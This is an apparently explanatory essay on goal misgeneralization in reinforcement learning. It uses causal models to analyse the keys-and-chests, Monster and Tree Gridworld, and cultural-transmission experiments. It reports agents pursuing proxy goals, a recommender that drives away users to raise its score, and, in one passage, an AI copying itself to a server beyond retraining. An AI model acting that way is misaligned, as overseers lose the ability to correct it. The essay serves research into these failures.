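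Matthew Barnett proposed the game in 2019. He planned to train an agent in mazes where chests are plentiful and keys are scarce. The agent could do well just by going from key to key, because it would nearly always run into a chest on the way. In a maze with many keys and few chests, the same habit would fill its inventory with keys but earn it little reward.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) carried out the plan in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues. They adapted Heist, a game from the same collection as their versions of CoinRun and the maze. In the original Heist, described in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, the agent collects up to three coloured keys and uses each to open a matching lock before it reaches a gem, so no key is surplus. In the adapted game, any key opens any chest,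 so a level can hold more keys than the agent can use. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests.

### Keys in the middle of the chain

The following model is a reconstruction from those rules, counting one point for each opened chest.

- $E = N_E$: the level, with its walls, its $K$ keys, its $C$ chests and all their positions. In training, $C = 2K$.
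- $A = \pi(E)$: the route the agent takes.
- $P = \mathrm{keys}(A, E)$: the number of keys the route picks up, which is at most $K$.
- $G = \mathrm{opened}(A, P, E)$: the number of chests the route reaches with a key in hand, which is at most $P$ and at most $C$.
- $R = G$.

```
      ┌───────────┐
      │           ↓
E ──→ A ──→ P ──→ G ──→ R
│           ↑     ↑
└───────────┴─────┘
```

The arrow over the top is there because the agent has to walk to a chest as well as hold a key. The arrows along the bottom represent the supply of keys and chests. The graph treats the route as a single variable, although the agent chooses each step after seeing what it has picked up so far. A fuller graph would have a copy of every variable for each time step.

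Keys are a mediator in this graph. The agent finds keys by searching the maze, uses them to open chests, and gets reward for opening chests. If someone removed all the keys from the maze, the agent would get no reward, however well it searched.

The arrow from $P$ to $G$ is causal in the interventional sense, like the link from moving right to reward in CoinRun. If someone adds a key to the agent's inventory on a training level, a competent agent opens one more chest and earns one more point, so the correlation between keys and reward isn't spurious in the ordinary sense.

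Some of the correlation between keys and chests may still come from confounding. The level $E$ has arrows into both $P$ and $G$, so a maze full of dead ends could separately lower the number of keys collected and the number of chests reached. Across many levels, this would make the correlation slightly stronger than the effect of keys alone would. But the extra key would still open an extra chest, so confounding doesn't explain the agent's mistake.

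### What one more key is worth

If the agent has enough time and takes its keys to chests whenever it can, the number of chests it opens is

$$G = \min(P, C)$$

One more key therefore adds

$$\min(P+1, C) - \min(P, C) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } P < C \\ 0 & \text{if } P \ge C \end{cases}$$

Take an invented training level with 4 keys and 8 chests, and an invented test level with 8 keys and 4 chests.

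| Keys collected | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chests opened, training level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – | – | – | – |
| Chests opened, test level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Every key adds a reward in the training level, but the last four keys add nothing in the test level. The supply of chests is an effect modifier because it changes how much reward a key adds. In training, the agent could never collect more than $K$ keys and there were always $2K$ chests, so $P < C$ always held and the value of a key never changed while the agent was learning.

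The ratio of chests to keys matters here only when there are fewer chests than keys. Even if a training set varied the ratio from one to ten chests per key, every key would still open a chest.

With more chests in the maze, an agent that pursues only keys also opens more chests by chance, because it walks over them more often. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that the agent goes to chests deliberately. If a maze has 80 open squares and 8 of them hold chests, a ten-step walk to the next key crosses one chest on average. With 4 chests, the average is half a chest. So pursuing keys worked in training partly because the agent came across chests on the way to keys, as Barnett had intended.

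Surplus keys also cost time. Training discounts later rewards, which means that each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below one. Koch and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999. If chests open at steps $s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_m$, the total discounted reward, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* writes it for its own version of the game, is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \gamma^{\,s_i - 1}$$

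Suppose that every object in the 8-key test level lies ten steps from every other.

| Order of collection | Chests open at steps | Discounted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Key, chest, key, chest, and so on | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 3.81 |
| Four keys, then four chests | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 3.75 |
| Eight keys, then four chests | 90, 100, 110, 120 | 3.60 |

Fetching all eight keys first lowers the discounted return, as Koch and colleagues say, but in a level like this the agent loses only about 5% of the best possible reward unless it runs out of time before it gets to the chests.

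Collecting several keys in a row can be the best strategy, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* points out. Suppose the agent has just picked up a key, another key is 2 steps away, and two adjacent chests are 30 steps away in the opposite direction. If it goes straight to the chests, it opens one at step 30 but has to walk back for the second key, so it opens the other at around step 90. If it takes the nearby key first, it opens both by about step 35. An agent holding several keys may therefore still be pursuing the intended goal. It is no longer doing so once it goes out of its way to collect more keys than it needs for the remaining chests.

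### The same arrows with different supplies

The test replaced the rule $C = 2K$ with $K = 2C$, a soft intervention on $E$ that leaves the equations for $P$, $G$ and $R$ unchanged. Keys still open chests, and opening chests still gives reward. The CoinRun test removed the arrow from the end of the level to the coin, but here the training and test graphs are identical, and only the equation for $G$ shows why a key can lose its value.

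Some keys became worthless only because the numbers of keys and chests both changed. Doubling only the keys in the invented training level gives 8 keys and 8 chests, and halving only the chests gives 4 of each, so either way every key still has a chest to open.

Koch and colleagues compare this kind of shift to one in human evolution. A drive to eat high-calorie food served reproduction well where food was scarce, but often leads to obesity where food is plentiful. Calories still keep people alive and keys still open chests, but surplus calories and surplus keys do no good.

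### What the agent did

On the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. The game shows the keys in the inventory as icons in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those icons while chests were still unopened. Koch and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests.

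Langosco and colleagues give few numbers for this experiment. They counted how often the agent did the unintended thing with the permeable wall in CoinRun and the yellow gem in the maze, but here they say only "routinely" for the extra keys and "occasionally" for the icons. They also include a learning curve, on which the reward is much lower for the test levels than for the training levels.

This gap is hard to interpret because neither version of the paper gives the number of keys and chests in the levels. For example, an agent could score at most 4 points in a training level with 4 keys and 8 chests, but at most 2 in a test level with 4 keys and 2 chests. So an unknown part of the gap may come from test levels having a lower maximum score. Judging by the discounting example, delay probably explains little of the gap. Time spent on the icons could explain more, since an agent stuck in the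 corner opens no chests.

Barnett had suggested writing two agents by hand, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible, and seeing which one the trained agent resembles. Running all three on the same test levels would show how much reward the trained agent was losing, but Koch and colleagues report no such comparison.

### Did the agent want keys?

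The behaviour has at least three explanations. Koch and colleagues favour the view that the agent valued keys for their own sake. In a comment on the account by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi proposed that the agent may have learned the order "all the keys, then all the chests". Such an agent does pursue chests but wastes time by collecting every key first. Or the agent may have mistaken the icons in the corner for keys in the maze.

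The perceptual error could explain why the agent kept looking for keys, as well as its trips to the corner. The agent had no memory of earlier frames, so the icons were its main evidence that it was carrying any keys. If it mistook them for keys it had yet to collect, it might not have registered that it was holding any. An agent with exactly the intended goal would then keep looking for a key, because it would act as though it had none.

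These explanations predict different behaviour if someone changes the level partway through an episode, when the agent is already carrying several keys.

| Change | Keys are an end | All keys, then all chests | Icons mistaken for keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the remaining keys | Opens chests only by chance | Goes to one chest after another | Heads for the icons |
| Remove the remaining chests | Keeps collecting keys | Keeps collecting keys | Loses interest in keys |
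| Move the icons to another corner | Carries on as before | Carries on as before | Heads for the new corner |

Removing the keys is the most useful of these changes, because each explanation predicts a different result. adamShimi asked a similar question, whether the agent goes on to open all the chests when it doesn't get stuck on its inventory. The answer isn't clear from the published descriptions. The agent collected the keys before opening "the last chest", which suggests it had already opened others and is some evidence against a strict order of work. But an agent carrying a key will open some chests just by walking through the maze's narrow corridors.

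Removing the chests is a limited test of the agent's goal, because every route then earns zero and even an agent with the intended goal has no reason to leave the keys alone. A better test would leave a single chest in one direction and several keys in the other, so that going for the keys delays a reward. That would show whether surplus keys attract the agent, but not whether it would turn to the chest afterwards.

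Hiding the icons would be an ambiguous test of the perceptual explanation, because it would remove both the objects that drew the agent to the corner and the agent's main evidence that it was holding a key. If the agent then kept collecting keys, it might be because it valued them or because it could no longer tell that it had any. Moving the icons might also confuse the agent, but the direction in which it set off would still be informative.

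Koch and colleagues report none of these tests. The version in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, which trains mostly on levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, comes closest to testing the effect of the icons. Its agent receives a set of grids instead of a picture, with the keys it is carrying and the keys in the maze on separate grids. Agents still collected too many keys when they had seen few levels of the opposite kind. This suggests that over-collection doesn't need icons that look like keys, but the game and network are different, so the result can't show what happened in the original. This version also can't show what an agent does when the chests run out, because an episode ends once the agent has opened as many chests as the level allows.

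Both explanations could also be true. An agent that valued keys and mistook the icons for keys would collect too many keys and also go to the corner, which is what Koch and colleagues saw. The two behaviours might then belong in different categories, because collecting eight keys when four would do is competent pursuit of the wrong goal, while pushing towards icons that no move can reach looks at least partly like a capability failure. Without counts of each behaviour, we can't tell how much of the lost reward each one caused.

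### Why a means could become a goal

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because they are less sparse than opened chests but still correlate with them in training. On a successful training run the two are about equally common, since each key opens one chest, but early in training keys are more common. An unskilled agent can find a key by chance at any time, but it needs a new key for every chest it opens.

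Keys give no reward, so some part of training has to turn their frequency into an incentive to collect them. The critic, which estimates future reward, is a plausible candidate. A reward tended to follow soon after the agent picked up a key, so an accurate critic would raise its estimate at the pickup. Training strengthens actions that lead to a higher estimate than expected, so it would strengthen picking up keys. On the training levels the critic's estimate would have been correct, because each key was worth about one chest. It would mislead only if the critic had learned the value of a key without learning that the value depends on the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic only in CoinRun, so nobody has established that this happened.

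Another possible explanation is that training favors simpler goals. The essay *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that a simpler goal takes fewer of a network's parameters to specify, so more settings of the whole network would produce it and training would be more likely to find one of them. "Collect keys" is simpler than "collect keys while chests remain for them" because it leaves out a variable. The essay presents this as a suspicion and proposes experiments that its writers had not run. A reader replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more. That could also explain why the agent pursues keys, since it has to learn to reach them before it can learn anything about chests.

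### Shields and monsters

Shah and colleagues built a game with nearly the same structure, called Monster Gridworld. The agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with 5 apples, 5 shields and 5 monsters. It earns 1 point for each apple. The monsters chase the agent, and it loses a point in each collision unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The agent can carry up to 10 shields and earns nothing for picking them up.

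Like a key, a shield is a means to an end here, but it prevents a loss instead of producing a gain. Each shield can destroy at most one monster, and there are 5 monsters. Shields are useful only while monsters remain, and after that the agent should collect apples.

Shah and colleagues trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, the agent trained on the longer episodes picked up shields only about as often as an agent moving at random.

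*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists the goals that might explain this. "Collect apples" fails in training because the agent loses points to monsters, and "collect shields" fails because it earns no points from apples. Three other goals do about equally well in training: collecting both, collecting shields only while monsters exist, and collecting exactly five shields before turning to apples. According to the essay, the agent's behaviour in long episodes best fits collecting both. Shah and colleagues instead describe a spectrum from preferring shields only when monsters are present to always preferring them, and place the agent somewhere in the middle. The key collector may also lie between two pure goals, since it sometimes visited chests.

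The two experiments changed the effect modifier in different ways. Koch and colleagues altered the supply of keys and chests before the test began. Shah and colleagues changed only the length of the episode, and the agent then often destroyed all the monsters itself, which made its shields worthless.

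## Tree harvesting: an agent whose own skill changes its situation

In CoinRun and in keys and chests, the researchers changed the levels between training and test. Shah and colleagues also built a game, Tree Gridworld, in which nobody changes anything, yet the agent still runs into conditions it hasn't learned to handle. The game starts with ten trees on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent sees the whole grid and gets 1 point for each tree it chops down, which removes the tree from the grid. New trees grow quickly when many are standing and extremely slowly when none are.

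Unlike CoinRun, the game never ends or resets, and the agent keeps learning as it acts, so there is no separate test phase. To fit the game into their definition, Shah and colleagues treat everything the agent has experienced up to a given moment as training data and whatever it meets next as the test. The same team's post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* applies this split to learning systems in general, so a system that keeps learning can still misgeneralize its goal.

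The intended goal is to chop trees sustainably, which means chopping less when trees are scarce so that new ones keep appearing. The proxy is to chop trees as fast as possible. The reward has no term for sustainability, but it is correct for the intended goal because the sustainable policy collects the most points in a game that never ends.

### How fast the trees grow back

At each step with fewer than ten trees standing, a new one may appear on a random empty square. If $n$ trees are standing, the probability is

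$$r(n) = \max\left(r_{\min},\; r_{\max}\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+n_{\max})}\right)$$

For their published run, Shah and colleagues set $r_{\min}$ to one in a million, $r_{\max}$ to 0.3 and $n_{\max}$ to 10. With five trees, for example, the fraction is log 6 / log 11, or 0.747, and multiplying it by 0.3 gives 0.224.

| Trees standing | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a new tree per step | 0.000001 | 0.087 | 0.173 | 0.224 | 0.260 | 0.288 |
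| Average wait in steps | 1,000,000 | 11.5 | 5.8 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

The regrowth rate falls slowly while many trees remain and sharply when few are left. Going from nine trees to five slows regrowth by about a fifth, while going from one tree to none slows it by a factor of about 87,000.

In the long run, the agent can't chop more trees than grow, so it should keep the number of trees at a level where new ones grow quickly. New trees grow fastest when there are nine, but none grow when the grid is full at ten, so an agent that aims for nine loses growth whenever it is slow to reach the tenth tree. Keeping seven or eight leaves room for new trees when the agent is slow, and it slows growth only a little. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* also gives seven or eight as the best number to keep.

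### One step of the graph

Chopping affects the number of trees, which affects later chopping. A structural causal model can't contain a cycle, so the graph needs a separate copy of each variable for every time step. The reconstruction below shows one step, with a prime marking a variable's value at the next step.

- $E$: the trees now standing, $n$ of them, and where they are.
- $A = \pi(E)$: the agent's move, which its current policy $\pi$ selects.
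- $P = 1$ if the move chops a tree; otherwise $P = 0$.
- $R = P$: the reward.
- $E'$: the trees in $E$, minus any tree just chopped, plus a new one with probability $r(n)$ if $n$ is below ten.
- $\pi' = \mathrm{update}(\pi, E, A, R)$: the policy after learning from this step.

```
π ──────────────────────→ π′
│                         ↑
↓                         │
A ────→ P ─┬──→ R ────────┘
↑       ↑  │
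│       │  └──────────────┐
│       │                 ↓
E ──────┴───────────────→ E′
```

For readability, the drawing leaves out the arrows from $E$ and $A$ to the new policy. It also simplifies the learning, since real algorithms update a policy from batches of many steps.

The rewarded feature $G$ is the number of trees chopped over the whole run. It doesn't appear in the drawing because it is the sum of $P$ over all the steps. A chop adds 1 to this sum immediately and also changes the stock, which changes how many trees the agent can chop later. The stock is therefore a mediator, and also an effect modifier, because the value of one more chop depends on how many trees are standing. With ten trees standing, chopping helps in both ways, since no new tree can grow until one is chopped. With nine, a chop lowers the chance of a new tree at each step by only 0.013. If the agent chops the last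 tree, it gains a point and then waits a million steps, on average, for the next one.

Unlike the earlier graphs, this one has an arrow from $R$ to $\pi'$. In the CoinRun test, training had stopped, so low rewards couldn't alter the policy, but here the policy is a mechanism node that keeps changing. Kenton and colleagues already drop the common assumption that a model's mechanisms are independent of one another, and the tree agent's policy depends on the regrowth rule through the rewards it has earned so far.

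### Why chopping faster looked right

A hypothetical beginner moves almost at random and has a 1% chance per step of chopping any given standing tree. On a full grid, it chops a tree about every ten steps, and a replacement appears after about three and a half, so the stock averages about 9.5 trees. If the beginner learns to chop twice as often, it earns twice as much reward, and it can keep that up indefinitely because the trees still grow back in time. "Spurious correlation" would be the wrong term here too, since chopping faster really did cause more reward, both immediately and in the long run.

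The rules "chop whenever possible" and "chop only when more than six trees are standing" differ only when six or fewer trees remain. That happens in about 1% of this beginner's steps, so nearly all of its experience fits both rules.

The next table shows how skill changes this by comparing regrowth with the chopping rate of an agent that always walks straight to the nearest tree. For these rates, we assume that trees are scattered at random and that the agent chops a tree by stepping onto it. The nearest tree is then about 2.3 steps away when nine are standing, 3.1 when five are, and 6.7 when one is. The last column gives the rate for an agent with the same aim that takes five times as long to reach each tree.

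| Trees standing | New trees per step | Chopped per step, direct route | Chopped per step, five times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Both agents pursue the same goal, but it becomes ruinous only when the agent is skilled enough to harvest trees faster than they regrow. The fast agent does this however many trees are left, so the stock keeps shrinking towards the point where regrowth nearly stops, while the slow agent always falls behind regrowth and leaves the grid nearly full. When one tree is left seven steps away, the fast agent has a 53% chance of reaching it before another appears. The slow agent needs 35 steps, so its chance is 4%.

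### From A to D

Shah and colleagues mark four points on their published run. At A, the agent isn't yet good at chopping, and there are many trees. By B, it chops efficiently and keeps chopping as the trees run out. Between B and C, there are almost no trees and almost no reward for a long period. By D, the agent has learned to chop sustainably. According to *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, the policy at A and B went for trees regardless of how many were left, while the policy at D chopped only when more than six remained.

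The wait between B and C was long mostly because $r_{\min}$ is small. With no trees to chop, the agent had nothing to learn from until one happened to appear. If $r_{\min}$ were zero, the formula would give exactly zero for an empty grid, since log 1 is zero. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* concludes that an agent in such a world would never recover. Its learning algorithm would keep running, but with no trees there would be no reward to learn from.

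The post uses this to argue that continued learning is not a dependable safeguard, because a system can take an action that ends useful learning. It gives the example of an AI system that copies itself to a server where it can no longer be trained. The tree agent supports this argument only modestly. It shows that an agent can accidentally cut off the experience that would correct it, but the designers chose the number that determines whether the damage is permanent.

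*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* treats the result as reproducible because the published distribution of tree counts comes from 256 instances of the experiment. One team ran all of them. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) describes an independent rebuild, which its developer wrote from the published description because the original code was never released. The rebuilt game uses richer graphics and a different learning algorithm. An agent had begun learning to chop trees by about 100,000 steps, but the developer had not yet attempted the long run needed to see whether the tree population collapses.

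### A shift from inside

In every earlier case, someone replaced an equation at test time. In Tree Gridworld, the equations for regrowth, chopping and reward stay the same throughout. Only the policy changed, in response to the rewards. As the policy improved, the agent reduced the stock of trees, which put it in situations where its two candidate goals required different behaviour.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call this kind of change an *auto-induced* distributional shift, meaning one caused by an algorithm's own behaviour. If a system that predicts car crashes warns drivers well enough that they stop crashing, it causes such a shift in its own data. If the system had learned from summer data, the first snow would also be a shift, but not an auto-induced one, because snow falls whether or not the system exists.

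That second shift is good, and Krueger and colleagues stress that auto-induced shifts are not bad in themselves. In reinforcement learning, designers usually want the agent to change its situation for the better. The sustainable tree agent also causes a shift, bringing the stock down from nearly ten trees to seven or eight and holding it there. Both policies change the distribution of trees, but only the fast one changes it in a way the agent can't easily reverse.

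This makes the case hard to classify. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) separates goal misgeneralization, where the original and shifted distributions are given, from auto-induced shift, where the system alters the distribution in pursuit of reward. The tree agent shows both. The proxy-distinguishing shifts in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* also need separate distributions for training and deployment. The tree agent plays only one game, and its own behavior affects how many situations distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, from about 1% for the invented beginner to nearly all of them after the trees collapse. Research on continual learning mostly doesn't cover the case either. In *Forager*, Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe most experiments in that field as one-off studies in which the experimenters add a hidden change to the task.

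Krueger and colleagues worry about a different danger, that a system will learn to improve its score by changing its data. Their example is a recommendation system that scores well by driving away the users whose clicks are hard to predict. For some learning setups, they propose *context swapping*, which rotates several learners through several copies of an environment so that no learner benefits later from what it did to a particular copy. This worked in tests on very simple problems but failed in their simulation of content recommendation.

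Context swapping would probably do harm in Tree Gridworld. Sustainable chopping is worthwhile there because the agent will still be around when the trees grow back. A learner that moved on to another grid would leave any tree it spared to its successor, so it would have no reason to hold back.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) shows what can happen when an agent that holds back has to share the benefit with others. Twelve agents collect apples, which regrow faster when more apples are nearby. Once an area is stripped, no apples regrow there until the next episode. For about 900 episodes, the agents were clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. Then the agents became good at harvesting and stripped the grounds, until they were collecting less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. After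 about 1,500 episodes, the harvest recovered, largely because the agents had learned to knock each other out of the game for 25 steps at a time, which left fewer of them harvesting at once.

The sequence of plenty, collapse and recovery looks like the tree agent's, but the causes differ. Each of the twelve agents can take apples that the others leave, so each may be pursuing its own reward sensibly while the group does badly. The tree agent has no competitors and is the only one harmed by its chopping, so its collapse can't come from a conflict of interest.

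### Holding the number of trees still

We can't tell from the run alone how a policy's behaviour depends on the number of trees. Trees become scarce only after the agent has become skilled, so comparing chopping on full and sparse grids would also compare a beginner with an expert. The policy is a confounder in the strict sense, because it is a common cause of the number of trees and the chopping.

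Shah and colleagues get around this with a measure they call *affinity*, which describes how strongly a policy goes for trees at each possible number of trees. They take the policy from one point in the run, set the number of trees, and make any chopped tree respawn at once. In causal notation, the quantity to estimate is the rate of chopping while the number is held at $n$:

$$q_\pi(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[P \mid do(\text{number of trees} = n),\ \pi\right]$$

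This intervention replaces only the equation for the next stock. *Causal Discovery from Changes* (2013) calls such a replacement a mechanism change and assumes that each mechanism in a causal model can change without affecting the others. In the graph, the change removes the arrow from chopping to the number of trees, but chopping still affects where the trees are.

```
In the run:      P ──→ number of trees ──→ later chopping
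In the test:     P     number of trees ──→ later chopping
                             ↑
                        set to n
```

The raw rate isn't yet a measure of preference. Even an agent that ignores trees will bump into more of them on a crowded grid, and a keen one will reach them sooner. One way to allow for both is to place the policy on a scale between a random walker and an agent that chops as fast as possible:

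$$a_\pi(n) = \frac{q_\pi(n) - q_{\rm rand}(n)}{q_{\rm fast}(n) - q_{\rm rand}(n)}$$

A policy scores 1 if it chops as fast as possible, 0 if it chops at the random walker's rate, and below 0 if it avoids trees. Suppose that with eight trees the random walker chops 0.08 per step, the fastest agent 0.40 and the policy 0.36. The policy then scores 0.28/0.32, or about 0.88. If the rates with two trees are 0.02, 0.20 and 0.01, it scores slightly below 0. Such a policy chops when trees are plentiful and avoids them when they are scarce, as the one at D did. The policies at A and B would each score about the same with two trees as with eight, but the one at A would score lower because it was less skilled.

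During such a test, every chopped tree returns immediately, so the best policy is to chop at full speed however many trees there are. An agent that kept learning under these rules would eventually lose its restraint, so the policy has to stay frozen. In Kenton and colleagues' terms, the test is a post-policy intervention, and it measures a habit learned under the old rules.

A high score on a sparse grid is harder to interpret. The beginner has rarely seen a grid with only two trees, so its high score there may mean only that it has never learned to treat such a grid differently. This also makes the measure useful before anything goes wrong, because evaluators who ran it at B, or even at A, could have seen that nothing in the policy would slow the agent down as the trees ran out.

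### Monsters that run out

The agent in Monster Gridworld, the game with shields and apples, also uses up part of its environment. After training on 25-step episodes, it kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes even after it had destroyed all the monsters.

A 25-step episode is too short for the agent to learn about a world without monsters. To destroy all five, it would have to pick up a shield and meet a monster every five steps, while also collecting apples on a 14-by-14 grid. A 100-step episode leaves time for a stretch with no monsters. On their video page, Shah and colleagues also show an agent trained on episodes of this length, which switches to collecting apples almost exclusively once the monsters are gone. These clips are hand-picked, though the page also links to randomly selected ones.

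| | Monster Gridworld | Tree Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent uses up | Monsters | Trees |
| What it then does too much of | Collecting shields | Chopping |
| What the researchers changed | Episode length, from 25 to 200 steps | Nothing |
| The policy during the shift | Frozen | Still learning |
| Why the shift came when it did | The agent had more time | The agent had more skill |

The monster agent therefore failed only because of an outside change, and its policy couldn't improve afterwards, whereas the tree agent's policy did improve.

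Both games took some work to set up. Shah, writing from memory in a comment on *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, says the first monster agents ran away from the monsters, so the team made the monsters faster than the agent. Other agents seemed to wander without planning a route, perhaps because the grid was so crowded with apples and shields that planning hardly helped. Tree Gridworld began as a version of the monster game without resets, but the team found no algorithm that could learn it, and the agent typically didn't even learn to collect shields. They removed the shields, and the simpler game worked after a little tuning. The two results therefore show that this failure can happen, but they are weak evidence of how often it would happen in a game that nobody had adjusted to produce it.

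### Was the agent short-sighted, or just untrained?

If the designers discounted later rewards heavily enough, ten trees now would be worth more than a steady supply, and the agent would fell every tree on purpose. The collapse would then be optimal for the objective the agent was trained on, and the fault would lie with the designers' choice of discount.

Shah and colleagues don't give the tree agent's discount factor, γ, but they trained the agent with an algorithm called V-MPO, using its developers' settings for Atari games. *V-MPO* (2019) lists a discount factor of 0.997 for agents that learn a single game and 0.99 for agents that learn many. An agent that keeps about eight trees standing chops about 0.27 trees per step, which is worth 0.27/(1 − γ) in discounted reward. Judging by the rates in the earlier table, an agent that takes the direct route to every tree would chop about 30 trees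 and empty the grid in very roughly 110 steps.

| Discount factor γ | Keep about eight trees | Fell everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.997 | about 90 | about 26 |
| 0.99 | about 27 | about 20 |

Sustainable chopping earns more under both settings, though not by a large margin at a discount factor of 0.99. By the same rough method, the two policies are about even near 0.98, so the objection would be a strong one if the team had discounted future reward much more heavily than their source did.

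The run itself provides better evidence, because the agent learned to chop sustainably by D with the same reward and, presumably, the same discount as at B. If that discount had made cutting down every tree the best policy, training would have given the agent no incentive to stop.

In one sense, the agent at B hadn't finished learning, since it improved later. That doesn't rule out goal misgeneralization under the definition by Shah and colleagues, which requires that the agent could have picked up the intended behaviour with little tuning, relative to learning the task from scratch.

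The agent at B already had nearly all the skills the intended behaviour needs. It could walk to trees, chop them and see the whole grid. It still had to learn to leave trees alone when there were few. Under that rule, even a nearly bare grid recovers quickly. By the regrowth formula, a grid with one tree left would have seven after about 38 steps, on average, if the agent didn't chop any.

Perolat and colleagues provide some evidence that a lone agent can learn such restraint. When they trained a single agent in their apple game, its harvest rose steadily without collapsing, and it nearly learned the best policy for the map. But the game reset every 1,000 steps, so an agent that had stripped the map of apples could try again with a fresh supply, which the tree agent could not do. The comparison suggests that resets, rather than a lack of ability, made the difference, though the two experiments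 also differ in their regrowth rules and learning algorithms.

The tree agent took a long time to change its behavior, which doesn't look like quick tuning. But it must have spent much of that time waiting for trees, and an agent learns almost nothing from steps on an empty grid, so the step count exaggerates how much it had to learn. A fairer test would be to copy the policy at B, train the copy briefly on grids that start with one to ten trees, and compare it with a new agent that gets the same training. If the copy learned restraint much sooner than the new agent, it would meet the requirement of quick tuning. If both took equally long, the collapse at B would count as a capability failure under this definition, however purposefully the agent chopped.

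## Cultural transmission: a partner who was always right

The tree agent recovered because its rewards kept changing its policy. An agent built at DeepMind had learned to follow a partner. When the partner led it to the wrong places, it kept following, despite repeated penalties within a single episode that it was able to notice.

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) built the agent to study cultural transmission, by which they mean learning useful behaviour from another player in real time and keeping it after that player has left. A peer-reviewed version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, followed in 2023. Before it appeared, Shah and colleagues paired the finished agent with worse partners. DeepMind (2022) describes the result as a failure that its researchers "didn't design", and *more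 examples of goal misgeneralization* lists it among the cases that researchers did not deliberately induce.

### Five spheres in a hidden order

The game takes place on a square of bumpy ground with obstacles and, in the tests by Shah and colleagues, five coloured spheres. At the start of each episode, a program picks a random circular order, and the agent has to keep visiting the spheres in that order. The first sphere the agent enters always earns 1 point. After that, the agent gains 1 point for entering the next sphere in the order and loses 1 point for entering a wrong one. After a mistake, the agent starts afresh from wherever it is, and going back into the sphere it has just left earns nothing. Following the order in reverse also earns points, so 2 of the 24 possible circular orders are right, and a random guess has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

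The agent is not told the correct order for visiting the spheres. It senses the terrain, the spheres and other players through a grid of beams that measure distance, and its network also receives the reward from the previous step. For part of each training episode, a scripted *expert bot* accompanies the agent and visits the spheres in the correct order. The agent gets no reward for the bot's visits.

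Bhoopchand and colleagues call the agent MEDAL-ADR, after the ingredients of its training: a memory, the expert, dropout (the expert's disappearances), an attention loss that makes the network keep track of the expert, and automatic domain randomisation, which adjusts the difficulty of the training worlds.

### The hidden order as a common cause

The following model, reconstructed from those rules, describes a single visit after the first, in an episode where the agent and its partner travel together. It leaves out the terrain.

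- $E = N_E$: the hidden order, which the program draws afresh for each episode.
- $P = \mathrm{next}(E)$: the sphere the partner visits next.
- $G = \mathrm{next}(E)$: the sphere that will earn the agent a point.
- $A = \pi(P, \text{memory}, \text{last reward})$: the sphere the agent visits.
- $R = 1$ if $A = G$; otherwise $R = -1$.

```
P ←── E ──→ G
│           │
↓           ↓
A ────────→ R ──→ next A
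```

This is confounding in the strict sense. The hidden order determines both the partner's path and which visits earn reward, and neither causes the other. Moving the partner to a different sphere would not change which sphere gives the reward. In CoinRun, by contrast, the end of the level determined where the coin went.

The yellow line in the maze also involved a common cause, but every target there was yellow and line-shaped. Here, the order of the spheres changes between episodes and the agent can't observe it directly, so a partner is worth watching. Bhoopchand and colleagues argue that if an agent could observe everything that determines its reward, and could learn about each situation separately, the expert's behaviour would add no information and training would not teach the agent to use it. So the confounding made the partner informative, and "spurious" is a poor word for a correlation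 the agent needed. Following the expert also caused reward in training, just as moving right did in CoinRun.

Because the agent earns reward for following the order in either direction, Bhoopchand and colleagues could check that it took its path from the partner. The bot picked a direction at random, and the reward did not favor either one. In 1,000 trials, the agent went in the bot's direction in every round it completed correctly.

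The agent also kept following the bot's path after the bot left, so "follow the partner" has to include repeating what the partner did. Bhoopchand and colleagues don't know whether the agent remembers a route over the ground or the order in which to visit the spheres. They suggest moving the spheres when the bot leaves to find out which it is.

### Cutting the arrow, or replacing its rule

Shah and colleagues tested the agent with an expert, a random bot and an *anti-expert*, which visits the spheres in the worst possible order. The random bot and the anti-expert change the same equation in different ways.

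A random bot chooses its next sphere without regard to the hidden order. This removes the arrow from $E$ to $P$, so there is no confounding and the partner's path carries no information about which visits are rewarded.

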